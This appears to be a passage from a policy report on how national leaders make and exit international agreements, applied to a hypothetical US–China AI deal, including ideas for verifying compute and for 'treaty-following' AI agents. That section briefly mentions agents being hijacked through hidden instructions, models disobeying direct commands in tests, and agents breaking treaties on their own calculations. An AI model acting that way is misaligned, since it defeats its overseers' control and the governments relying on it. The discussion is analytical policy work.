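On paper, Xi needs other people's consent to make a treaty, just as an American president usually does. China's constitution, excerpted in the NUS Centre for International Law's *Compilation of provisions on treaty practice* (2012), divides treaty-making among three institutions. The State Council, China's cabinet, concludes treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify the important ones, and the president carries out its decision. (The full Congress, China's legislature, has nearly 3,000 members and normally meets once a year, so its Standing Committee of about 170 handles most legislative business.) The Chinese president has no separate treaty power like the one American presidents claim under Article II of the US Constitution.

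### Which agreements need the Standing Committee

China's *Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties* (1990) sends six kinds of agreement to the Standing Committee:

- treaties of friendship and cooperation, peace treaties and "similar treaties of a political nature"
- agreements on territory and borders
- agreements on judicial assistance and extradition
- agreements that contain provisions inconsistent with Chinese laws
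- agreements that the parties themselves have made subject to ratification
- "other treaties and agreements subject to ratification"

The last item is circular, so the government has a good deal of choice. The State Council alone can approve other agreements, if its own rules or the parties require approval. The rest need no further consent after signature. Officials file them with the State Council, or register them with the foreign ministry if a single ministry made them. A hotline agreement between two ministries, as in clause 1, could need only this registration.

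The State Council added detailed rules that took effect in January 2023. They list ten types of treaty that go to the Standing Committee and require government lawyers to check a text for conflicts with Chinese law before anyone signs it, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022). China Justice Observer's *China Promulgates Regulations for Conclusion of International Treaties* (2022) adds that they set time limits for each stage. It is unclear how the government settled on these rules. Chang (2024) writes in *The Core of Observing the Conclusion of Treaties and Agreements* that officials published a different draft for comment in 2017, which disappeared without explanation.

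The Standing Committee can ratify treaties quickly. In April 2026 it received a friendship treaty with five Central Asian countries at the start of a session, Newsgd reported, and had ratified it by the time the session closed, according to Xinhua's *Top legislature concludes standing committee session* (2026). In 2025 it took four weeks to ratify a convention creating a mediation organisation in Hong Kong. The new organisation, IOMed (2025), announced that the committee had attached a declaration that China would not take its World Trade Organization disputes there.

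Nobody in Beijing opposed those treaties, so they don't show whether the Standing Committee would ever refuse one. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which China signed in 1996 and still hasn't ratified, is more revealing. For years Chinese diplomats said the legislature was reviewing it, but the more likely reason for the delay is that China's leaders don't want to be bound before the United States is. An American negotiator should therefore take "the Standing Committee is considering it" to mean that the leadership has decided to wait.

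### What a treaty does inside China

Chinese law is less clear about what happens after ratification. Zhao Jianwen (2010), a Chinese legal scholar, argued that treaties rank below the constitution and above ordinary statutes, but acknowledged that neither scholars nor legislators had settled the question. *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China* (2023) settled one part of the question by providing that treaties may not contravene the constitution. The legislature's staff wrote in an opinion published in its 2023 yearbook that nobody had found a conflict in more than 500 multilateral conventions and 20,000 bilateral treaties. This could mean that reviewers catch every conflict before signature, or that no one with the authority to find one has looked closely.

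The 2023 law also requires China to fulfil its treaties in good faith. The next article adds that carrying them out "shall not undermine the sovereignty of the State, national security and public interests". Chinese officials could cite that clause to turn inspectors away from a data centre. The clause would not excuse breaking a treaty under the Vienna Convention, but it directs Chinese officials to put those national interests ahead of treaty duties.

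### The Communist Party's control

The same law places all foreign relations under the Communist Party's "centralized and overall leadership" and assigns policymaking to a "central leading body for foreign affairs." That body is a Party commission chaired by Xi. Under the State Council's rules, officials must report any treaty involving vital national interests to the Party's Central Committee before concluding it. The Party therefore effectively decides before the State Council or the Standing Committee votes.

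Xi's own preferences probably weigh heavily in that decision. Rudolf (2023), a legal scholar, told the commission that advises the US Congress on China (USCC) that Xi's core role in the Party is part of the key message of official legal doctrine. The commission itself concluded in *CCP Decision Making and Xi Jinping's Centralization of Authority* (2022) that Xi's preferences have an outsized effect because national and local governments must follow his agenda. USIP's *Beijing Strategy for Asserting Party Rule by Law Abroad* (2022) goes further and calls Chinese law a political tool of the Party. All three are American sources or testimony to American officials, but the Chinese statute is almost as direct about who is in charge.

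The legal procedure is still useful, because through it thousands of officials learn that the leadership has made up its mind and get a text to carry out. But it gives no one outside the leadership a way to stop a treaty or to insist that China keep one.

### Clause 2 in Chinese procedure

Suppose the two governments want clause 2, on human control of nuclear launches and major military operations, to be legally binding. The Chinese side would probably go through these steps:

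1. Officials report the proposal to the Party's Central Committee, and Xi decides whether to go ahead.
2. The foreign ministry drafts the Chinese text with the defence ministry. The Central Military Commission would have the main say over its content. MERICS's *China Security and Risk Tracker 04/2022* (2022) describes the commission, which Xi chairs, as China's top military decision-making body. It reports to the Central Committee, not to the State Council.
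3. Government lawyers check the draft, and the State Council approves it. If the Americans win major changes, the new version goes back to the State Council.
4. Xi, the premier or the foreign minister signs. None of them needs a document to prove authority, but a general ordinarily would.
5. The State Council sends the text to the Standing Committee, either as a treaty "of a political nature" or because the two governments agreed on ratification. After the vote, Xi ratifies it as president.
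6. Xi orders the armed forces to comply, this time as chairman of the Central Military Commission.

Xi holds all three relevant jobs, so he is unlikely to lack the power to take the last step. An American president can also give the order to the forces without anyone else's approval, so the two countries' procedures for clause 2 differ little.

### Clause 4 in Chinese procedure

The difference is much larger for clause 4, which limits the frontier models that private companies may build. The foreign ministry would draft it with the agencies that regulate AI and the technology industry, and officials would again report it to the Central Committee. The lawyers would have to decide whether the clause conflicts with any Chinese statute. It probably doesn't, because no statute gives companies a right to train models of any size. The State Council could then arguably approve clause 4 without the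 Standing Committee.

The State Council has approved limits on industry before. According to the foreign ministry's list of treaty actions for 2010, it decided on 30 January that year to accept two amendments that tightened the Montreal Protocol's controls on production and trade, and both bound China from August. The precedent isn't exact, because the 1990 law provides for "acceptance" only of multilateral agreements, and a two-country deal on AI would need the State Council's approval under a different article. Other countries had adopted the amendments in 1997 and 1999, so China took more than ten years to complete a procedure that required a single cabinet decision.

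For something as important as AI, the leadership might well choose the Standing Committee anyway, and American negotiators could ask for the text to require ratification. Whichever body approved the clause, the State Council could issue a regulation to enforce it. A Chinese developer could not ask a court to strike the regulation down and would have no opposition party to lobby. It would be harder to get provincial governments to enforce a limit against companies that bring them jobs and tax revenue.

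### Xi's word against a president's

Under international law, Xi can bind China with a promise just as an American president can bind the United States, because both are heads of state. Xi's authority to do this comes from the presidency rather than his leadership of the Party. Deng Xiaoping, for example, dominated China for years without ever being its head of state. The two countries' promises differ in what happens after they are made.

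Xi's promise is worth more than an American president's in some respects. Xi can make Chinese companies obey clause 4, while an American president would need a statute to make American companies obey it. China's constitution has set no limit on the president's terms since 2018, whereas Trump leaves office in January 2029. Leaving a treaty is also harder in China, at least on paper, because its 1990 treaty law requires the same procedure for withdrawing as for joining. American presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own authority.

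But a committee that can ratify a treaty in a week can abandon it just as quickly. If Xi quietly allowed a favoured laboratory to exceed the limit, no Chinese legislator could demand documents, no competitor could sue, and a journalist who found out could not safely publish. In the United States, legislators, competitors and journalists could all challenge a president who did the same. Xi can therefore deliver more than a president can, but he offers less assurance that he will keep complying.

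China's record on earlier commitments is mixed. On 25 September 2015, the same day as the promise on commercial hacking, Xi stood beside Obama and said that China did not intend to pursue "militarization" of the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. By 2018 China had placed missiles on artificial islands there. Chinese officials called these facilities defensive, and Xi had stated an intention rather than accepted an obligation. Still, he gave this assurance personally, on a military subject, and it did not restrain the armed forces for long.

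A formal treaty worked little better over Hong Kong. In the 1984 Joint Declaration, China promised Britain that Hong Kong's system would remain unchanged for 50 years after the 1997 handover. In 2017 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the declaration no longer had any practical significance. Beijing imposed a national security law on the territory in 2020, and in 2021 Britain declared China in continuing breach of the declaration. China denies this and maintains that Britain has no say over Hong Kong.

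The trade agreement that Trump and China signed in January 2020 included purchase targets that anyone could check. Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute, calculated that China bought 57 per cent of the American exports it had promised to buy over two years. The pandemic explains some of the shortfall, and the targets were also unrealistic from the start.

The ozone treaty is the most useful case for clause 4, because it also required Beijing to control private companies. China officially ended production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that global emissions were rising again, and monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese officials raided factories and tightened enforcement, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. The national government apparently hadn't ordered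 the violations, but it didn't stop them until foreigners could measure the emissions.

These four cases were chosen for their relevance, so they can't establish a general rate of compliance. They suggest that China is more dependable when the subject is technical and outsiders can see what is happening than when its leaders think sovereignty or security is at stake. AI is both a technical and a security matter, and outsiders can't detect a training run the way they can detect a gas that drifts over South Korea.

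### Russia

Russia's parliament has a wider formal role than China's. Under the Federal Law *On International Treaties of the Russian Federation* (1995), a treaty needs ratification if it:

- requires new or amended federal laws, or sets different rules from existing ones
- concerns basic human and civil rights
- concerns Russia's borders or territory
- concerns the basis of relations between states, Russia's defence capability, disarmament, arms control, or peace and security
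- gives an international organisation some of Russia's powers or makes its decisions binding on Russia

The parties can also agree to require ratification for any other treaty. Parliament ratifies by passing a law. According to the Russian lawyer Y. M. Kolosov, the lower house, the Duma, votes first, and the upper house, the Federation Council, must then consider the bill. Clause 2 would need ratification because it concerns defence, and clause 4 because it would require new law. A treaty in force overrides a conflicting statute, so the Duma, unlike Congress, could not cancel clause 4 in domestic law simply by passing a later statute.

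A Russian president can apply a treaty provisionally before parliament votes on it. According to an undated Russian statement published by the United Nations, the government was applying more than 120 treaties this way, mostly on trade, energy and tariffs.

A negotiator can learn little from the text of the law about how much parliament matters. President Boris Yeltsin signed START II, a treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons, in 1993, but the Duma did not approve it until 2000. The vote was 288 to 131 in the Duma and 122 to 15 in the Federation Council, according to FAS. The ratification law, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *START II Resolution of Ratification*, tied the treaty to American conduct on other arms agreements and required the president to consult both houses in an emergency. START II never took effect, partly because of those conditions.

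In 2023 the same institutions revoked Russia's ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty in four weeks. President Putin raised the idea on 5 October, complaining that the United States had never ratified the treaty. The Duma voted 415 to 0 for revocation and the Federation Council 156 to 0 (Kuramitsu, *Russia 'Deratifies' Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 2023). The Duma finished on 18 October and Putin signed the law on 2 November (Meduza, *Putin signs law revoking Russia's ratification of Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 2023). Russia remained a signatory and promised not to test unless the United States did.

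The main change since 2000 was that the Duma no longer had an opposition willing to resist the president. Requiring parliamentary consent makes a promise more reliable only if parliament might refuse.

### Britain and the European Union

The British government can negotiate, sign and ratify treaties under inherited royal powers. Before ratifying a treaty, ministers must lay it before Parliament for 21 sitting days (days when both houses meet) under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010. If neither house objects, the government can ratify. If the House of Commons votes against the treaty, ministers must explain why they still want to ratify it and wait another 21 sitting days. The Commons can delay ratification indefinitely by repeating that vote. If only the House of Lords objects, ministers can ratify once they have explained why. The Lords voted in January 2024 to delay an asylum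 treaty with Rwanda, and the government ratified the treaty three months later.

The act doesn't cover political promises or treaties that bind on signature, and ministers can bypass it in exceptional cases. A British prime minister could therefore agree to clause 2 almost alone. Clause 4 would need an Act of Parliament, because British treaties don't change domestic law by themselves. A government with a secure Commons majority can usually pass one.

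The EU has no single leader who could make such a deal. Under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, authorises negotiations, usually with the European Commission as negotiator. The Council later decides whether to sign and conclude the agreement, often by a qualified majority, though some subjects require unanimity. The European Parliament must consent if the agreement covers a field in which it makes law jointly with the Council. Clause 4 would need its consent because the two made the AI Act jointly. Clause 2 would mostly be up to national governments, which keep control of their armed forces.

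Any member state, the Parliament, the Council or the Commission can also ask the EU's Court of Justice whether a planned agreement is lawful. In 2017 the court blocked an agreement with Canada on airline passenger data until the two sides changed it. The process is slow, but a concluded agreement binds the EU's institutions and all its member states, and a change of government in one country doesn't undo it.

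### Whether autocracies are believed less

The common assumption that dictators can promise anything but shouldn't be believed is broadly right about procedure, as clause 4 shows. Research gives much weaker support to the assumption that democracies find it hard to make promises but keep them.

James Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), the usual starting point, models a crisis as a contest in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers a political penalty at home, called an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation continues. This risk makes a threat more believable, because a bluffing leader would be less willing to take it. Fearon expected democracies to have an advantage because voters can punish their leaders.

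Jessica Weeks disputed that advantage in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008). Most autocrats depend on generals, party officials or relatives who can also remove them. Weeks argued that foreign governments will believe an autocrat if those elites can coordinate to punish the leader and dislike backing down, and if outsiders can see that punishment is possible. In her tests, democracies had no significant advantage over most kinds of autocracy, with exceptions such as regimes built around one person. China under Xi's predecessors fitted her model of a party that could restrain its leader, but it fits less well now that Xi has no obvious rivals. Later historical case studies found that audience costs seldom mattered much, even in democracies.

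These theories also concern threats, which differ from promises of restraint. Audience costs hold a leader to a promise only if the audience wanted it kept. Some American voters would punish a president for breaking an AI agreement with China, but others would cheer, and Chinese nationalists might also cheer if Xi broke it.

Studies of military alliances are a little closer, because an alliance is a promise to make a sacrifice later, but their findings conflict. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch found in 2004 that democracies were less likely than autocracies to help an ally at war. Brett Ashley Leeds found in 2003 that democracies were less likely to violate the specific terms of their alliances. The findings may differ partly because the studies measured different things, since many alliances don't oblige a country to join every war its ally fights.

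A 2009 study by Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel found that when a new leader depended on different social groups from the last one, autocracies became more likely to break their alliances, but democracies did not. Allies usually share an enemy, which the United States and China do not, so the finding may not carry over to AI. If it does, a Chinese promise would be most at risk when Xi leaves office. Xi is 73, and the Party has named no successor.

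## How long executive commitments last

Nobody knows when Xi will leave office, but Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029. The next president could drop an AI agreement with China that same day if it was based only on Trump's promise.

The Chinese government might still have good reasons to rely on a president's word. Some benefits arrive quickly, and a later president can't take back chips that have already reached China. China can also stop keeping its promise as soon as the United States does. And a president who can't get 60 votes in the Senate may have nothing firmer to offer. Chinese negotiators would want to know how much China could lose if the agreement ended early, which depends partly on who can end it.

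### Who can end an agreement

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a state can leave a treaty as its text allows, or at any time if all the parties agree. If the text doesn't mention leaving, Article 56 generally rules it out, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Article 62 also allows an exit after a fundamental change that nobody foresaw. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) suggests that such a change could occur if a country outside an AI agreement had a realistic chance of overtaking its members. But negotiators can already foresee that, so a government would be unwise to count on Article 62.

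American law is less settled, because the Constitution explains how to make a treaty but not how to end one. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) describes how the practice changed. In the 19th century, presidents and Congress generally ended treaties together. In 1899 President William McKinley's administration ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland without Congress, and over the next century it became normal for presidents to act alone. Most scholars of the subject now think a president may withdraw alone if international law permits it and Congress hasn't forbidden it.

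A president can end the other forms at least as easily. A successor can drop a sole executive agreement or a non-binding commitment without anyone's permission. A president can probably also use the exit clause in a congressional-executive agreement, though some scholars think Congress has to agree. But a president cannot repeal the statute that carries out the agreement without Congress.

The Supreme Court has had one real chance to settle whether a president can end a treaty alone. In December 1978 President Carter announced that he would recognise the government in Beijing and end the American defence treaty with Taiwan, which either side could leave on a year's notice. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. As Gillman, Graber and Whittington recount in *Goldwater v. Carter*, the trial judge ruled that historical practice required the Senate to take part, but an appeals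 court disagreed. In December 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without hearing argument. Four justices thought it raised a political question that courts should not decide, and Justice Lewis Powell thought it was too early to decide because Congress as a body had not yet opposed the president. Only Justice William Brennan addressed the main issue, and he sided with Carter on the narrow ground that presidents decide which governments to recognise.

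Congress first took a clear position in December 2023, when it barred the president from leaving NATO without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress. Trump said in April 2026 that he was "absolutely" considering leaving, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026).

The Justice Department might advise a president to ignore a law that limits his power to withdraw from an agreement. In 2019 Congress required 120 days' notice before any withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly over each other's territory to observe their forces. Trump withdrew in 2020 without giving that notice. The department then argued that the power to leave treaties belongs to the president alone and that Congress can't restrict it. As far as the Congressional Research Service can tell, no administration had publicly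 claimed this before.

Courts would probably be more willing to decide a NATO case than they were in 1979, because the president would be defying a statute. Finding someone with the right to sue would be harder. Experts who met in July for Brookings' *Envisioning the Legal Fight over NATO Withdrawal* (2026) suggested Americans who work directly for NATO (perhaps fewer than 100 people), companies with NATO contracts, or one house of Congress. Two members of the House have since proposed a stricter law, under which any withdrawal would lapse after 30 days unless Congress approved it (Raufoglu, 2026, *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push 'NATO Shield' Bill*).

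Congress could write a similar law for an AI agreement, but finding a plaintiff would be even harder. Most developers would welcome the end of the limit in clause 4, so hardly anyone could show an injury from a withdrawal. The best remedy would be to ban spending on an unauthorised withdrawal, as the NATO law does, because one house of Congress has a better claim to sue when a president misuses public money. Even with such a ban, a president could remain in the agreement and appoint an agency head who never enforced it.

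### The Iran deal and the Paris Agreement

Iran and six powers, including the United States and China, concluded the Iran nuclear deal on 14 July 2015, after 20 months of negotiations. Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium, and the other countries lifted sanctions. The Obama administration treated the deal as non-binding. In March 2015, before the deal was concluded, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke it with the stroke of a pen.

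Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018, less than two and a half years after it took effect. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Trump could restore the sanctions without a vote because Congress had let the president choose whether to waive them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the Iran Nuclear Deal* explains. Iran waited a year before exceeding the limits, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, compared with the 3.67 per cent the deal allowed. Biden tried to revive the deal and failed, and Trump's 2026 memorandum with Iran came only after a war.

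The Paris Agreement on climate change was binding, although the emissions targets that countries set under it were not. Obama signed the papers to join on 29 August 2016 without asking the Senate. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but no country could give notice until the agreement had been in force for three years, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice. The United States therefore remained a member until 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. Biden rejoined within a month of taking office. Trump announced a second withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025, which took effect only a year later because the three-year wait had passed.

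The Paris Agreement's binding form and exit clause delayed the first US withdrawal by more than three years, a protection the Iran deal lacked. But the delay did little for the climate, because the Trump administration stopped pursuing Obama's emissions target while the United States was still a member. Senate approval might not have helped either. In January 2026 Trump also decided to leave the UN's main climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992.

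Executive Functions concludes from such reversals that American commitments of every legal kind are "increasingly and foreseeably unreliable". That is fair for subjects that divide the two parties, as Iran and the climate did. An AI agreement between Trump and Xi might divide them differently. Democratic leaders already want to regulate AI, so a Democratic successor would have less reason to cancel a limit on frontier models than Trump had to cancel Obama's agreements. The chip sales in clause 3 would be more vulnerable, because members of both parties dislike them.

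### Whether treaties last longer

The legal scholar Julian Nyarko, in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019), tested whether agreements approved as treaties outlast executive agreements. He studied all 7,966 agreements from 1982 to 2012 that appeared in the State Department's annual list of agreements in force. About 5 per cent were treaties, and 20 per cent of all the agreements had ended by 2012.

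Nyarko used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to compare how long patients live. His model compares the rates at which treaties and executive agreements of the same age drop off the list. It can also include agreements that were still in force in 2012, even though nobody knew how long they would last. He adjusted for the president, subject, partner country and the president's support in the Senate.

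Treaties lasted much longer than executive agreements. For a typical agreement concluded in 1982, Nyarko estimated a 15 per cent chance that a treaty would end by 2012 and a 50 per cent chance that an executive agreement would. His explanation is that a president will work hard for 67 Senate votes only when a promise matters, so other governments can infer from the choice of a treaty that the president is serious.

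If this is right, the gap should be wider when the president has little support in the Senate. It was only slightly wider. Treaties dropped off the list at about 27 per cent of the rate for executive agreements when support was low, and at about 31 per cent when it was high. Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary.

The study provides little evidence about promises that rest on one president's word. The State Department's list doesn't separate sole executive agreements from the far more numerous ones that Congress authorised. To check whether sole agreements explained his result, Nyarko assumed that they made up the shortest-lived tenth of executive agreements and excluded that tenth. Treaties still lasted longer. His data did not include non-binding commitments, such as the September promise on an AI dialogue.

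Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objected that Nyarko had left out how long governments meant each agreement to last. For example, the United States made many three-year agreements to sell surplus crops to poorer countries. When one expired, the two governments often signed another with new quantities. Nyarko's method counts each expiry as an ending, even when the cooperation continued. In Koremenos's own sample of 76 agreements involving the United States, executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to deal with unpredictable conditions and to have an end date. Presidents may therefore choose the form that suits the problem, and the problem may determine how long the agreement lasts.

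Swaine (2019), in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, added that the list doesn't record why an agreement ended. The United States or the other country may have withdrawn, or the two may have replaced the agreement with a better one. Swaine also doubted that rivals ask for treaties as proof of commitment. Nyarko had cited two arms control agreements with Moscow as examples, but American senators had insisted on the treaty form in both cases.

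Nyarko's study found that treaties stay in force longer than executive agreements, even after adjusting for subject. But agreements under the same subject heading can be meant to last for different lengths of time. Two governments might use an executive agreement for a three-year food sale and a treaty for something permanent. The study therefore doesn't show that the same AI agreement would last longer if the Senate approved it. Treaties can also have fixed terms, and New START expired when its term ended.

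Koremenos's theory also suggests that an end date can make a promise easier to believe. In 1962, coffee-growing countries agreed on export quotas. Brazil wanted to fix its large share, while African countries expected their harvests to grow. The countries would have found it almost impossible to agree on permanent quotas, but each could accept temporary ones. They renegotiated the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent.

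### Verification that does not depend on trust

If no legal form can guarantee that an agreement will last, the governments can at least make sure that neither is surprised when it ends. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report for MIRI, examines how the United States and China could check on each other even if both were willing to cheat.

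They start with the chips, because chips are easier to track than secret data centres are to find. Inspectors could begin at once by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Later, a server at a known place could check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must come from within about 300 kilometres. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key. If someone extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place, so the chips must be very hard to tamper with.

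The inspectors would then need to know what the chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart describe several methods:

- **Accounting for chip time.** The owner keeps a register of every job. Inspectors re-run a sample of the jobs in a data centre that both governments trust, and check that the remaining hours are too few for a forbidden training run.
- **Limits on connections.** Technicians divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones outside. The groups can still answer users' questions, but they can't exchange data quickly enough to train a large model together.
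- **Secure processors.** A tamper-proof device beside each chip records what is in its memory and confirms that this matches the declared job, without revealing the developer's secrets.
- **Interviews and whistleblowers.** Inspectors question staff, and both governments protect employees who report violations.

If a data centre with 30,000 H100 chips can account for 95 per cent of their time over 100 days, 150,000 chip-days are missing. A training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 2.9 million chip-days, so this data centre could not have done it alone in the missing time. But 20 such data centres could have done it together, if their owners had found an efficient way to train one model across many sites. Inspectors would therefore have to add up the missing time for the whole country.

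Most of these methods were not ready in 2024. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of the secure processor in less than two years and fit it to existing chips, but most other methods needed years of research. They also focused on the first stage of training, and connection limits would work less well against reinforcement learning because much of that work looks like answering users.

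Physical visits can replace much of the missing technology if both governments allow them. In the United States, such visits depend on the warrants and the statute that clause 5 needs. But even perfect verification does not stop a government from leaving an agreement. Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal even though the inspectors there did their job well.

### Benefits in stages

The governments can also exchange benefits gradually, so that neither has much to lose at any one time. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for yearly deliveries of fuel oil and, eventually, two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years, under two American presidents. In late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of a secret uranium programme, the deliveries stopped and North Korea restarted its reactor. When the agreement failed, the United States and its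 partners had not handed over the power reactors, which were by far the most valuable part.

For AI, the United States could license chips in batches, approving each batch only after inspectors confirmed that China had kept the limit for the previous three months. This method works less well for a promise to share future profits from advanced AI. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, points out that a country with a large lead could stop paying, because by then the others would have little power to object.

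### End dates and exit rules

Finke studied how nine earlier agreements on weapons and the environment could end. None set conditions for the whole treaty to lapse once it had achieved its purpose. Their terms for ending mostly covered a country that wanted to leave early. A common clause lets a country withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have endangered its "supreme interests".

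An AI agreement needs something more, because its members may want to loosen the limit once they know how to build stronger models safely. Finke compared several possible conditions for doing so:

| When the limit loosens | Reflects the real danger | Easy to verify | Preserves sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a fixed time | Low | High | Medium | High |
| After extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
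| If AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Once a joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Once safety research has advanced enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Progress in safety research is the most relevant condition, but nobody can yet define how much is enough. Finke therefore recommends a limit that lasts five years while a new organisation works out the conditions. If the members couldn't agree on them by then, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. Any member could leave earlier on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it.

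The four months' notice is meant to let members leave in time if a country outside the agreement buys enough chips to match them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would need to be free to leave by the time the outsider was ready. In a deal between only the United States and China, an election or a quarrel over Taiwan is a more likely reason to leave, and the other side would want a longer warning. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice. But a president who believed the country was in danger might ignore a requirement that long, while four months is short enough to respect.

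A fixed end date has its own drawbacks. As Finke notes, developers who expect the limit to expire can use the final months to prepare for a much larger training run, and everyone who wants the limit gone knows when to lobby. The date at least makes the agreement predictable. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, could not end before December 31, 1936, and ending it then required a signatory to give two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended on the earliest possible date.

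### AI agents that follow treaties

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a more unusual substitute for trust. Governments increasingly use AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Developers would design these agents to obey their government except where an order would break a particular treaty. If an official told such an agent to start a training run above the limit in clause 4, it would refuse. The other government would then need fewer inspections, because the restraint would be built into the agents.

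The article argues that ordinary AI agents could make treaties harder to keep. An agent loyal to its government but indifferent to law might break a treaty because it calculated that doing so would help. Other countries could not tell whether anyone had ordered it to. Unlike a human official, the agent would not fear prosecution or talk to a journalist.

There are serious technical problems. An attacker could use hidden instructions or false credentials to take control of an agent. In tests, leading models have sometimes disobeyed direct commands, so they might also disobey a command to follow a treaty. Scher and Thiergart, who consider a similar idea, think it is probably feasible for 2024 models after a few years of work but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones.

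The agents would also have to interpret the treaty, and American and Chinese models might interpret the same sentence differently. The governments would therefore need agreed rules of interpretation or a tribunal whose rulings the agents had to follow. Each government would also have to prove that the agents it used every day were the ones it had shown to the other side, which would raise many of the same verification problems again.

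The article covers only agents that states use and leaves private ones for later work. That is a large gap for clause 4, because private companies build the frontier models. A government could also give the forbidden task to people or to an agent without the restriction.

For an agreement that rests on one president's word, however, the main weakness is political, because these agents would prevent a violation but not a lawful withdrawal. If the next president left the agreement, there would be no treaty for the agents to follow. Developers could try to build agents that kept to the old terms, but the software would then override an elected government's decision, and few countries would accept that. The proposal is more promising for clause 2, where both governments will probably want the rule to continue and mainly fear that a commander or a machine will break it.

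### A two-year limit before an election

Suppose Trump and Xi agree on a two-year limit on frontier models that begins on 7 May 2027, 18 months before the next presidential election. Congress has passed the necessary statute, and inspectors visit the large data centres every month. In return, the United States will license the export of 800,000 H200 chips to China in eight batches of 100,000, one after every three months of compliance. Either side can leave on four months' notice but must observe the limit until then.

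The next president takes office on 20 January 2029. Even if the new administration gave notice that afternoon, the notice period would end on 20 May, 13 days after the limit was due to expire. The new president therefore could not lawfully end this agreement early, but could still break it. If the administration refused the batch of chips due on 7 February, China would have kept the limit for three months without getting chips in return, and could then stop keeping it. That is the most China could lose from a broken promise on chips. If all 800,000 chips had been due at the end, China would have depended on a president whom Americans had not yet elected to deliver any of them.

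Trump could do more damage by leaving early himself. If he gave notice in January 2028, the agreement would end that May, halfway through its term. China would have received 400,000 chips and would not get the other 400,000. American inspectors would have learned where its main data centres were and how many chips they held, and China could not undo that. Its developers would also go back to competing against American companies that have more chips. Finke puts the American lead at around seven months, and it might grow faster after the limit ended than it did before the limit began.

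The United States would lose the second year of Chinese restraint and could not recall the 400,000 chips it had already delivered. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so those chips working together could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a week. If China left halfway through instead, the United States would be in much the same position, with one year of restraint for half the chips. If the United States had delivered all 800,000 at the start, it could have given them up for a few months of restraint.

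Both countries would lose time for safety research and face a sudden jump in AI capabilities, as their developers put a year of unused improvements into large training runs at about the same time. The four months' notice would give each side time to prepare, but they could also use that time to get ready to race.

### Whether fast progress makes short promises enough

A promise that lasts one presidential term might be long enough if the most dangerous developments in AI are only a year or two away. At its 2026 pace, OpenAI would take well under two years to reach the level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities. Koremenos's research also supports short terms when conditions are unpredictable, and a limit that negotiators set in 2027 would probably make little sense by 2035.

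But fast progress also increases the reward for cheating. When a leading model is only months ahead of its rivals, a government that broke the limit for 100 days could gain a large advantage. A short promise about AI therefore needs stricter checks than a long promise about a slow technology, and most of the best ways to check don't exist yet. Fast progress also makes the jump larger when the promise ends.

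Whether two years is enough depends mainly on what people do with them. If developers had a known security flaw to fix, or governments needed time to set up inspections, a short limit could achieve its purpose before it expired. But nobody can say how long it will take to learn how to control systems much more capable than people. Finke's plan lasts five to seven years, and MIRI thinks a halt might have to last for decades. The hotline and the rule on nuclear launches have no natural end date, so a two-year term would only add a risk that they lapse.

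Short promises are therefore enough for some clauses, but a limit on frontier models would probably need renewal. The two-year limit in the example would expire less than four months after a new president took office, perhaps before the administration had chosen its negotiators. It would be safer to set the end date in late 2029 and have Congress let the president extend the limit once without another vote. New START had such a provision, and Biden needed it in 2021, when the treaty was due to expire 16 days after his inauguration.

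## How advocates try to reach national leaders

Congress can approve an extension, but only a president can open negotiations with China. People who want limits on AI therefore compete with opponents of limits for the president's attention, and in 2026 the opponents often had easier access.

### Company chiefs and advisers with direct access

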